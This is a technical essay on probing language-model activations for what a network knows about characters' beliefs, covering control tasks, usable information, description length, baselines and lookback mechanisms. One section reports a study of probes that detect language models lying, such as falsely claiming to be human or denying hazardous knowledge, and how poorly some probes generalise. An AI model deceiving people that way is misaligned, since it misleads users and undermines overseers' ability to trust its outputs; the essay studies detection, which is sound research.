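The quadratic probe computed Noor's belief from the rectangle by multiplying the values for whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. The activation itself did not represent her belief. Using a stronger probe can therefore reveal knowledge that a weaker one would miss, but the probe can also work out the answer from facts that the network never combined.

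### Who works out what Noor believes?

Imagine three networks that all store the two facts as directions.

| What the network stores | Has it inferred Noor's belief? | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two facts only | no | fails | succeeds |
| The two facts, and her belief along a direction of its own | yes | succeeds | succeeds |
| The two facts, and her belief coded by magnitude | yes | fails | succeeds |

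The linear probe misses the belief in the network that codes it by magnitude, and the MLP detects the belief in the network that never inferred it. Using both probes doesn't distinguish the two networks, because the linear probe fails and the MLP succeeds on each.

Lee and Kondor's test of subject–verb agreement showed that probes can do this kind of inference. So when an MLP probe recovers Noor's belief, the network may have encoded the belief, or the probe may have inferred it.

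### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a word's activation and picks one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The activations came from ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so every "pizza" might count as an adverb. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

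| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe but 21.5 points less selective. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units restored more than half of the lost selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help. It lowered the selectivity of an MLP with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

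In a harder task, the probe had to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, which compares two activations through a single matrix of weights, reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6, while the two-layer MLP reached 93.9% with a selectivity of 1.9. The MLP was still more accurate after Hewitt and Liang tuned both probes for selectivity, by 92.8% to 91.0%. They concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, so a researcher who always picked the most selective probe would have missed it.

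The large MLP tended to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected a plural ending and a proper name separately, then combined them. If so, the probe was making its own inference. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

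### A control task for beliefs

Random tags test whether a probe can memorise. The worry about Noor is that the probe multiplies, so a control task for belief probing should require multiplication too. One could build it like this:

1. Choose twenty names and insert them into the stories, so that each name occurs equally often with true and false statements, and with characters who did and didn't see the change.
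2. Label ten of the names "heads" at random and the other ten "tails".
3. Let the control label be "yes" if the statement is true and the name is heads, or if the statement is false and the name is tails.
4. Train the same probe, with the same settings, on the belief labels and on the control labels, and test it on stories from new templates.

Like the belief label, the control label is an exclusive-or, but a coin flip replaces what the character saw. The network has no information about the coin flips, so a probe that predicts the control label must have learned them. In most cases, it must also have done the multiplication.

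If each template kept its own character instead of drawing from the shared pool of names, the names in the test stories would be new. Every probe would then score about 50% on the control and look selective.

Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Probe | Noor's belief | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78% | 52% | 26 |
| MLP | 90% | 84% | 6 |

The linear probe could hardly have reached 78% alone, so the network probably did some of the inference. The MLP's extra twelve points are harder to interpret. They may reflect knowledge that the linear probe missed, or they may come from multiplication within the MLP, which the control shows it can easily do. The MLP's low selectivity is a reason to doubt the 90%, but it is not evidence that the network lacks the knowledge.

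If anything, this control makes the MLP look better than it should. The probe has to memorise twenty coins, whereas "saw it" versus "didn't see it" is a single distinction shared by all the stories. The 84% may therefore understate how well the MLP can multiply.

### An unlimited probe finds everything

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can get, however complex. Their argument has four steps, in which X is the text, R is the activation and Y is the label.

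1. The purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between activation and label, I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R). H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(Y|R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activation.
2. A probe can only underestimate this quantity. Its expected cross-entropy is never below H(Y|R), so H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view there is no difference between extracting a property and learning the task.
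3. Processing cannot add information. The network computes R from X, so I(Y;R) is at most I(Y;X).
4. The network doesn't lose information either, as long as every text produces a different activation. This is a mild assumption, because there are only countably many texts and a continuum of vectors. An ideal decoder could then recover the text from the activation, so I(Y;R) = I(Y;X).

The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and say it casts doubt on probing as a scientific enterprise.

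The text of Noor's story determines what she believes, so on a balanced set of stories the mutual information between the text and her belief is one bit. It is also one bit between her belief and the activations at any site that receives the whole story, whether the network was trained on novels, on physics papers or not at all. An unlimited probe would therefore never miss knowledge, but it would also never show that a network lacks it.

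The fourth step is open to a minor objection. Computers store activations with limited precision, which Pimentel and colleagues set aside, and the activations for two texts may be too close together for any practical decoder to separate. The more important objection is to the first step, which makes mutual information the quantity to measure.

### Information that a limited probe can use

An army that intercepts encrypted messages has, by the standard of mutual information, learned a great deal about the enemy's plans. Without the key, it has learned nothing it can use. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example and define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, which for present purposes are probes:

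H_V(Y|R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(R)[Y] that any probe f in V can achieve

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

Here f(R)[Y] is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label, and H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about the label that remains with the best probe that doesn't see the activation. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

For the rectangle, the usable information about Noor's belief is zero bits if V contains only linear probes, and one bit if it contains quadratic ones. Suppose a later layer multiplies the two facts and writes the product along a new direction. The mutual information stays at one bit, but the linearly usable information rises from zero bits to one. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, this doesn't break the rule that processing cannot create information, because the layer only makes existing information easier to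 use. Processing can also make information harder to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information but little that is usable, which is how a linear probe misses knowledge.

In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt extends the idea, proposing that a system knows something if and only if it makes that thing easier to predict. He imagines two boxes that receive hard logic puzzles. One prints each solution as one of two nonsense words, and the user has to find out which word means "true". The other prints a unique serial number for each puzzle. Both outputs have the same mutual information with the solution, because the serial number identifies the puzzle and the puzzle determines the solution. But someone with the serial number still has to solve the puzzle. An untrained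 network that only gives different texts different representations is much like the box that prints serial numbers.

To measure what a network makes easier, one needs a baseline B, such as the bare word vectors. The simple comparison trains one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, and subtracts:

Perf(R) − Perf(B)

Conditional probing, which Hewitt developed with Ethayarajh, Liang and Manning, gives one of the probes both inputs:

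Perf([R;B]) − Perf(B) = I_V(R→Y | B)

The equality holds when performance is the negative of the cross-entropy. The two comparisons can disagree badly. Suppose characters are right about the world in 90% of stories, and an activation records only whether the character is mistaken, not what is in the pitcher. Let the baseline be whether the statement is true, and let V include products of the baseline and the activation. The baseline alone predicts the character's belief 90% of the time and the activation alone 50%, so subtraction gives −40 points. Together they reach 100%, a gain of 10 points over the baseline. A researcher who only subtracted would report that the network encodes nothing of interest about beliefs, even though the activation records which characters are wrong.

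Conditional probing can also help determine whether the network or the probe inferred the belief. Suppose the baseline is the outputs of two linear probes, one for "true" and one for "seen", and V is linear. On balanced stories, the baseline contains no usable information about Noor's belief, so whatever the activation adds must come from something the network computed beyond those two facts. If V can multiply, the same test fails because the baseline already supplies the full bit. The activation can't add anything, even if the network has inferred the belief, so the stronger probe would cause the miss.

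None of this determines which probe family to use. Hewitt regards the family as a hypothesis about how a network stores the property. He also accepts that any extraction method gives only a lower bound on the information a network contains, so finding little usable information with linear probes doesn't show that the network lacks the information.

### Counting bits

Another way to restrain a strong probe is to charge for the effort it needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In their "online" version, she sends a small first block without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything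 sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁·log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their activations)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code. In a second version, Alice pays for the probe's weights directly, and the results are similar.

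Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's random tags, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 1, the accuracies on the real and random tags differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, giving a selectivity of −2.6, but the code for the real tags is still much shorter.

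In an invented example about belief, the labels for 400 stories are sent in blocks of 50, 50, 100 and 200. The first block takes 50 bits. If the belief has its own direction, a probe might need 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label in the next three blocks, for a total of 110 bits. If an MLP has to learn the multiplication, it might need 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 bits per label, for a total of 240. Both probes could end with about the same accuracy.

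Description length measures how hard a label is to extract, which isn't quite the same as measuring whether the network or the probe inferred it. A probe with just one product in it might learn the rectangle from a few dozen stories and produce a short code even if the network had not made the inference. Compression alone doesn't prove knowledge either, since at layer 1 Voita and Titov's probe compressed even the random tags about tenfold compared with a code that treats all 45 tags as equally likely.

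### What the controls themselves measure

Selectivity assumes that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on GPT-2 by comparing the trained network with a copy whose weights they had randomly reset. They used two ordinary probes and their own method, in which they trained 200 artificial tokens placed before the input so that the frozen network would predict the label as its next token.

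| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Reset: real tags | Reset: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Resetting the network lowered accuracy on the random tags by 13 points for logistic regression, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting, so the control does not measure only the probe. The two checks also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained network, but it is the least able to learn the tags from the reset network.

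Hewitt and Liang found the opposite for ELMo. The linear probe's score on the random tags (its accuracy minus its selectivity) was 75.7% on an untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. The results may differ because that untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while the reset GPT-2 kept no trained weights. In both studies, control accuracy depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the word from its activation.

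If a network represented names very distinctly, a probe would score higher on the control task and its selectivity would fall, even if the network's knowledge about beliefs stayed the same. Traces of products between unrelated features would have the same effect. A researcher who sees low selectivity can therefore dismiss knowledge that is present in the network.

A random-weight baseline trains the same probe on a reset copy of the network. It can rule out that the architecture and the probe alone produced the score. In GPT-2, an MLP probe identified the type of a named entity, such as a person or an organisation, with 88.4% accuracy, against 35.9% on the reset copy, so most of that score depends on what the network learned. But this baseline can't rule out that training improved only the separate features that the probe combines. A network that had learned to track "true" and "seen", but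 not to combine them to infer anything about Noor, would still beat its reset copy by a wide margin under an MLP probe.

A strong random-weight baseline can also produce a false negative. On part-of-speech tags, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang warn that these scores could lead someone to conclude that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech. Selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 20.6), which suggests that the probe relied on word identity in the untrained network and on something more general in the trained one.

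An input-only baseline trains the probe on word vectors that haven't passed through the network's layers. It guards against giveaway words, since a probe could learn who missed the swap from the word "unaware" alone if the false-belief stories tend to contain it. The baseline can be hard to beat. Pimentel and colleagues compared the language model BERT with context-free word vectors in eleven languages, and they obtained a higher estimate of information about parts of speech from BERT in only five. An input-only baseline cannot rule out that the network worked out some facts and the probe combined them. For instance, judging whether the statement about the pitcher is true requires comparing it with the story, which no single word vector allows. The network may have made that comparison and the probe may have computed the rest.

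### Do expressive probes find more in practice?

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared how well different families of probes detect deception by language models in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. The label was whether the network's answer contradicted what it believed, so the results bear on social knowledge only indirectly. They trained the probes largely on one collection of lies and tested them on four different kinds, including claims to be human and denials of hazardous knowledge. The table gives the average AUROC.

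| Probe | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean (direction from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one) | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Truth2D (projects onto a plane for truth and negation first) | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression trained on the test set's own kind of lie, read after a follow-up question | 0.93 | 0.77 |

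The quadratic probe did worse than logistic regression on Mistral and better on Gemma. The gain on Gemma is doubtful because nearly all of it comes from the denials of hazardous knowledge, where logistic regression averaged 0.33 and the quadratic probe 0.51. The quadratic probe raised the average by replacing a usable, though reversed, signal with near-chance performance. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests.

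The last row is more informative because it also comes from a linear probe, but one that Moustafa and colleagues trained on examples of the same kind as the test and read at a different token. They changed both at once, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Still, the activations contained a good deal of linearly decodable information about these lies. The other probes missed it for reasons that had little to do with linear boundaries, and using a nonlinear boundary didn't help.

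Some limits on a probe also make its results depend on the choice of coordinates. Lee and Kondor fitted a full quadratic probe to synthetic data in 64 dimensions, transformed the coordinates at random, and rewrote the probe to match. Its scores stayed the same to about eleven decimal places. They also fitted a probe that could use only 50 products of coordinates, and kept those 50 products fixed when the coordinates changed. After the change, its R² was −18.3, far worse than predicting the average. So a probe confined to a few individual neurons, or to products of them, can miss a property merely because of how the network's axes are oriented.

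The same reasoning applies to Hewitt and Liang's remedies. A ten-unit hidden layer is equally restrictive in any coordinates, because the first layer's weights can compensate for a change of coordinates. (Lee and Kondor's classification covers only families where the sum of two probes is also in the family, so it excludes MLPs.) Weight decay penalises large weights, and how large the weights have to be depends on the coordinates, so it can suppress a signal in one network but not in an equivalent one.

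Sometimes the choice of probe family doesn't change the conclusion. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models a written series of turns, such as "right by 90 degrees", and probed for the direction the viewer would then be facing. MLP probes scored higher than linear ones throughout, but with both, accuracy was higher for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was also trained on images, than for the text-only LLaMA2-7B. Both also showed Qwen's accuracy rising up to layer 20 and then declining.

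That is reassuring for comparisons between models and layers, because a stronger probe can raise every score without changing their order. But a claim that knowledge is absent depends on the level of a single score, so a rise from chance to well above chance would reverse the conclusion. The MLPs may also have computed part of the answer themselves. Linear probes could decode the latest turn almost perfectly, so a probe that also had access to the previous heading could have added the two.

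### Showing knowledge and certifying its absence

Anyone claiming that a network knows what Noor believes should prefer a weak probe with high selectivity, because a stronger one might infer the belief itself. Certifying that the network lacks this knowledge takes a stronger probe, since a weak one might miss it. High accuracy on the control task then helps, because if an MLP can learn twenty coins and multiply them by the truth of a statement, but stays at chance on beliefs, it is hard to attribute its failure to an inability to multiply.

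A rough calculation shows how much a stronger probe gains and loses. The earlier estimate of how much evidence a failed linear probe provides gave each of five premises a 90% chance of being true. Suppose an expressive probe makes the premise about the form of the encoding certain, but raises the rate of false successes from 5% to 15% (both rates are invented).

| Probe | Confidence in each of the other four premises | A failure multiplies the odds of absence by | A success multiplies the odds of knowledge by |
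|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 2.3 | 12 |
| Expressive | 90% | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Linear | 99% | 7.0 | 17 |
| Expressive | 99% | 22 | 6.4 |

The linear probe gives better evidence for a positive claim in both cases. The expressive probe barely strengthens the evidence for a negative claim while the site, labels, inputs and sample are in doubt, but it helps a great deal once they are settled. If the expressive probe falsely succeeded more than about 20% of the time, its failures in the 90% case would be weaker evidence than the linear probe's.

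For an audit, it also matters less whether the probe or the network does the inference. If a small MLP can infer people's beliefs from what a network stores, another layer of the network could too, perhaps after a little further training. An auditor worried about manipulation might reasonably refuse to certify a network that stores all the information needed for that inference.

But if an auditor kept strengthening the probe without limit, every network that represents different texts differently would fail the audit, even one that has never been trained. A usable certificate therefore has to specify a family of probes and a baseline. For example, an auditor could certify that MLPs with up to 256 hidden units extract no more information about characters' beliefs from this network than from its reset copy.

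## Reading the wrong token, layer or component

A claim that a network lacks some social knowledge also has to specify where the probe read. Even an expressive probe will miss information that hasn't reached the probed token, and a transformer may keep a fact at the token where the text first mentions it until the fact is needed to process a later word. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have traced this process through particular models, token by token and layer by layer. They suggest that a network can correctly answer questions about a character's belief without holding the answer where researchers usually probe.

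### Why a network might wait for the question

A language model processes each word of a story without access to the words after it. If the story has five characters and ten objects, there are 50 possible beliefs of one character about one object, and 200 more about what another character believes about an object. Few of these will affect the prediction of the next word. A network could work them all out in advance, or it could store each fact with a label that attention can use to find it when a later word makes it relevant.

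Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that this is why models learn to look things up late. They traced the mechanism but didn't test this explanation, which would take training experiments.

If Noor's story ends before anyone asks about the milk, a network of this kind may not yet have computed what she believes. A probe on the activations at the story's last word would then score at chance, correctly indicating that they don't encode her belief. But the score would be misleading as a measure of what the network can do, because the network could still produce the answer as soon as a question arrived.

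### How Llama-3-70B looks up a belief

Prakash and colleagues wrote stories in which two characters work side by side. For example, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. They asked the model what one of the characters believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character didn't see it filled. They mainly used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and ran each experiment on 80 examples it answered correctly. They report the same mechanism in two other models and on BigToM, the source of Noor's story.

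Their method was to run the model on two stories, copy activations from one run into the other, and watch how the answer changed. For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", they arrived at the following account:

1. The network gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a code for whether it came first or second among its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee all came second.
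2. At the word "coffee", the network gathers the IDs of Carla and the cup and places them beside the ID of the coffee. The gathered IDs serve as an address.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network copies their IDs to the last token, where they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the drink's ID, "second".
4. The network uses "second" as a new pointer and fetches the word "coffee".

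Prakash and colleagues call each of these fetches a lookback. The table shows where copying activations had the predicted effect in Llama-3-70B.

| Layers | Tokens | What the network holds there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and containers | their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | drinks | the address, beside the drink's own ID |
| 34–52 | last token | the ID of the right drink |
| after 56 | last token | the drink itself |

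The evidence for the last two rows comes from copying an activation from one story into another. In the original story the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other story the order is reversed and the drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. When Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the other story into the original after layer 56, the model's answer was "tea". When they copied it at layers between 34 and 52, the answer was "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers the activation encoded only that the answer was the first drink, which in the original story was beer.

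A researcher might probe the last token at layer 45 for the drink that Carla believes is in the cup, using stories in which each drink comes first as often as second. On this account, the probe would fail because the activation encodes the drink's position in the story, not which drink it is. This is an inference, since the copying experiments show what the network uses at that site, and a probe might still find a trace of the drink that the network doesn't use. As with the Othello discs, different labels could help, and a probe at the same site for whether the answer is the first or the second drink should succeed.

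The network uses another lookback when a story states whether one character can see what another does. Prakash and colleagues inserted sentences stating whether Bob can observe Carla's actions. If he can, the right answer about Bob and the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The network forms a visibility ID at the inserted sentence, then uses it at the question to fetch information about the character Bob observed. They couldn't determine exactly what information it fetches, because stories with two characters allow several possibilities.

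Copying the activations of the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31 neither worked alone, but copying both together worked at every layer from about 10 onwards. This is probably because the pointer and the address have to match, and changing only one breaks the match. Interventions can therefore miss knowledge too, since changing one group of tokens at a time would have made the information about who could see whom seem absent from eight layers. A probe doesn't need the two copies to match, so it could probably have read the information from either group.

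### A slot for the colour and a router for the question

A network reading "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" has to keep two colours apart. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for where in the network this happens. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They trained distributed alignment search to find a small set of directions in the activations that affect which colour the model answers with. Replacing the part of an activation along these directions with the same part from another example changes the answer to the other example's colour.

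They found such directions, which they call a value slot, at the token that names the colour. Then they trained the slot on questions about Anna's belief and applied it to questions about reality. The swap changed answers about reality nearly as strongly, which should not have happened if the slot held specifically what Anna believes. The table gives the slot's effect on the other type of question as a percentage of its effect on the type it was trained on, where 0% is the effect of a random set of directions. Each figure comes from 96 examples held out from the search.

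| Model | Correct about belief / reality | Transfer between belief and reality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% / 100% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% / 97% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% / 97% | 87% |

Steele and colleagues report a range of 89–95%, which slightly overstates the result for OLMo-2. Still, in all three models the slot supplies a colour whether the question is about Anna or the world.

The separation appears at the end of the question. The researchers found a second set of directions there, the belief router, by copying part of an activation from a context about a different object in a different colour. If that part had contained a colour, the model would have answered with the colour from the other context, but it never did. Instead, in all 90 held-out examples for each model, the copying changed the answer to a neutral question from the real colour to the colour Anna believed the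 object to be. A separate router for reality had the opposite effect. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 during an otherwise normal run lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

The study also covers beliefs the model has to infer. Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Switching which painter Carol sees changed the model's answer about her belief in 99% of 200 cases on Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% on Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% on Mistral-7B. When the text states a belief, adding a clause about what the character saw changed no answers in Qwen and 5% in Mistral. Both kinds of belief fill largely the same slot. On 72 held-out examples per model, directions trained on one kind kept 74% to 97% of their effect on the other in the base models. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, directions trained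 on stated beliefs kept only 47% of their effect on inferred ones. So a probe trained on sentences like "Anna believes the cup is blue" might do poorly on Noor, whose belief the reader has to infer.

Most of this evidence comes from interventions, so what a probe would find is partly a matter of inference.

| Where the probe reads | What it has to predict | Expected result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
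| Only the slot's directions, at the colour word | whether the colour is believed or real | near chance | inferred from the 87–95% transfer |
| The whole activation at the colour word | whether the colour is believed or real | 100% | measured in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Any token before the question | whether the question will concern belief or reality | chance | later words cannot affect earlier activations |
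| The last token of the question | whether the question concerns belief or reality | well above chance | inferred from the router |

The entry for the slot is the least certain. The swaps show that the network makes little use of any belief tag there, but a tag could be present without affecting the answer. Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe on the whole activation at the colour words, and it separated the believed colour from the real one perfectly at layers 1 to 28. An ordinary probe could therefore find information at the same token that an intervention on the slot would miss.

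But the two successful probes in the table would prove little. At the colour word, a probe only has to detect that "believes" came shortly before. At the end of the question, it only has to tell "Anna thinks" from "in fact". Neither shows the ability that matters, which is combining these two pieces of information to answer "blue". A probe that tests for this at the end of the question should use the colour in Anna's belief as its label, with the colours and the order of the clauses balanced.

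The stimuli are also very simple, with a few colours, short names and a handful of templates. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models answered reliably enough for the test in only one of five samples of stories, although the slot behaved similarly in all five. One of the checks on the router failed in Qwen and was uninformative in Mistral. The slot and the router are well supported for simple sentences about painted cups, but it's unclear how far they carry over to more complex stories such as *Othello*.

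In a companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that some information reaches later tokens even when no question is asked. They gave smaller models texts such as one where a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, followed by "Consider the cup". Linear probes at the final "cup" in Qwen2.5-3B identified the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted colour with 94%, where guessing gives 25%.

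When the text had two objects, however, a probe at the word for one object could read the other object's colours almost as well as its own object's. The gap was only 7 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 9 points in Pythia-2.8b, and it disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The high accuracies seem to reflect mostly which colours the text had mentioned. Similarly, a probe at the end of a long chapter might recover that both oat milk and almond milk came up, but do no better than chance on which of them Noor believes is in the pitcher.

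The companion study also found that directions trained to control one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, largely control others, including beliefs, fiction and the past. Moving a probe to the router could therefore produce false positives. A probe for "Anna believes this" may also respond to paintings and memories unless its training data include them as negatives.

### Decodable at one token, active at another

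Information can be easy to read at a token where the network doesn't use it. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Their prompts contained a series of solved problems, such as words paired with their antonyms, and ended with a new word and the label "A:". They measured two things at various tokens in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

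A linear probe could reliably identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained, using activations at tokens throughout the prompt. To test whether an activation could also carry the task to a new prompt, the researchers copied it into one that had a word but no examples, and checked whether the model produced the word's antonym. This worked well with activations from the final colon, just before the answer, but mostly failed with those from the other formatting tokens. The same contrast appeared in Qwen3 models.

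None of these tasks involves people. If social knowledge behaves similarly, a probe halfway through Noor's story might easily detect that the story is about a mistaken character, but the content of her mistake would become readable only when the network has to use it. The result also shows that a probe may be most accurate at a site where the network doesn't use the information. Researchers who change activations to test whether the network uses the information should therefore try the tokens just before an answer, even if a probe was more accurate at another token.

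Copying a single activation also missed some of what the model had clearly learned from its prompt. On two counting tasks, it recovered less than half of the accuracy that the model reached with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that these tasks need a running record that no single token contains, or that copying one activation can't restart the process.

### Early, middle and late layers

Two studies of models that take video as well as text compared all the layers at the last token, and their results differ for the late layers. The earlier study, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), introduced GridToM, a set of short videos of a grid with three rooms. A yellow triangle watches a white one enter the red room and then goes into the green room. If the yellow triangle leaves its door open, it sees the white triangle move to the purple room. If it closes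 the door, it should still believe that the white triangle is in the red room. The researchers fitted a linear probe to every attention head of LLaVA-Next-Video, a model with 7 billion parameters. The probes were accurate for many heads from the middle layers to the last, but not for heads in the first layers.

*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) probed the same model on EgoToM, which uses real videos filmed by a person wearing a camera. The probes had to separate correct from incorrect answers about that person's goals, beliefs and next actions. On this benchmark, the useful heads were mostly in the middle layers, and accuracy declined towards the last layers. A researcher who read only the last layers might have concluded that the model had knowledge of beliefs on GridToM but not on EgoToM.

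The GridToM team suggest that information from such a simple world passes easily to the final layers. That may be right, but the labels also differ. For GridToM's false-belief stories, the positive examples used video from the yellow triangle's point of view, and the negative ones used video that showed everything. A probe could separate them by detecting which video the model had received, without any inference about belief. Bortoletto and colleagues, who used only text, also found information about a character's belief in the middle layers, while information about the true state of affairs appeared in the earliest ones.

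Both video studies read only the last token, so the weak results from early layers may mean only that the information hadn't reached that token yet. In Llama-3-70B, the facts about who can see whom were active at the visibility sentence from layer 10, but at the question and answer tokens only after layer 31. Probing every layer at the last token would wrongly suggest that the network works out visibility only after layer 31. In the last layers, which have to prepare the next word, information that doesn't help with that word may fade or change form.

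### One head or the whole stream

A probe on the residual stream can in principle detect anything a head or MLP has added at a token, unless a later layer has cancelled it. The stream is the natural place to start a search that aims not to miss anything, since one site covers the 32 heads in each earlier layer.

Probing individual heads has an advantage when data are scarce. In a typical model with a stream of 4,096 coordinates and 32 heads per layer, each head's activation has 128 coordinates. A linear probe then has 129 numbers to fit on a head and 4,097 on the stream. With 200 stories, the stream probe can fit its training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones, because a weak signal from one head is hard to pick out among thousands of other coordinates. A head probe can find the same signal with fewer examples if the researcher tries the right head.

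That proviso matters for social knowledge, because Zhu and colleagues' best head for what is in the pitcher was not their best head for Noor's belief. Steele and colleagues found a similar division in the companion study. They ranked heads by how strongly each one pushes the model towards the colour in the painting and, separately, towards the colour in reality. In all three models, no head was among the top heads for both colours.

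A probe on either component can still miss a connection that is stored across two tokens. In the lookback account, the network stores the connection between Carla and the coffee as a pointer at one token and a matching address at another until it uses the connection. A linear probe that reads one token cannot check whether two vectors match. A bilinear probe could, and so could a researcher who looks at where the heads direct their attention. Both methods require choosing among pairs of tokens, and a 200-token story has 19,900 pairs at each layer.

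### The last token and the answer token

Most probes in this literature read the last token, which is convenient because every text has one and all the earlier words can influence it. This assumes that the network has brought the information there and still keeps it. The assumption is reasonable when the text ends with a question the model is about to answer, because the network has to produce its answer from that activation. It is much weaker at the end of a story with no question after it, where the next word may have nothing to do with Noor, or at the end of a long reply, where the network mainly has to predict that the reply is over.

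Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured how much this assumption can weaken a probe. They had models answer questions in free text and trained linear probes to detect whether each answer was correct. In each reply they identified the exact answer tokens, which are the ones that determine whether the answer is correct. In a reply saying that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city, the exact answer is "Hartford". The table gives the probes' AUROC at three tokens for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and WinoBias tests whether a model resolves pronouns by gender stereotype.

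| Token | Mistral: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths | Llama: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

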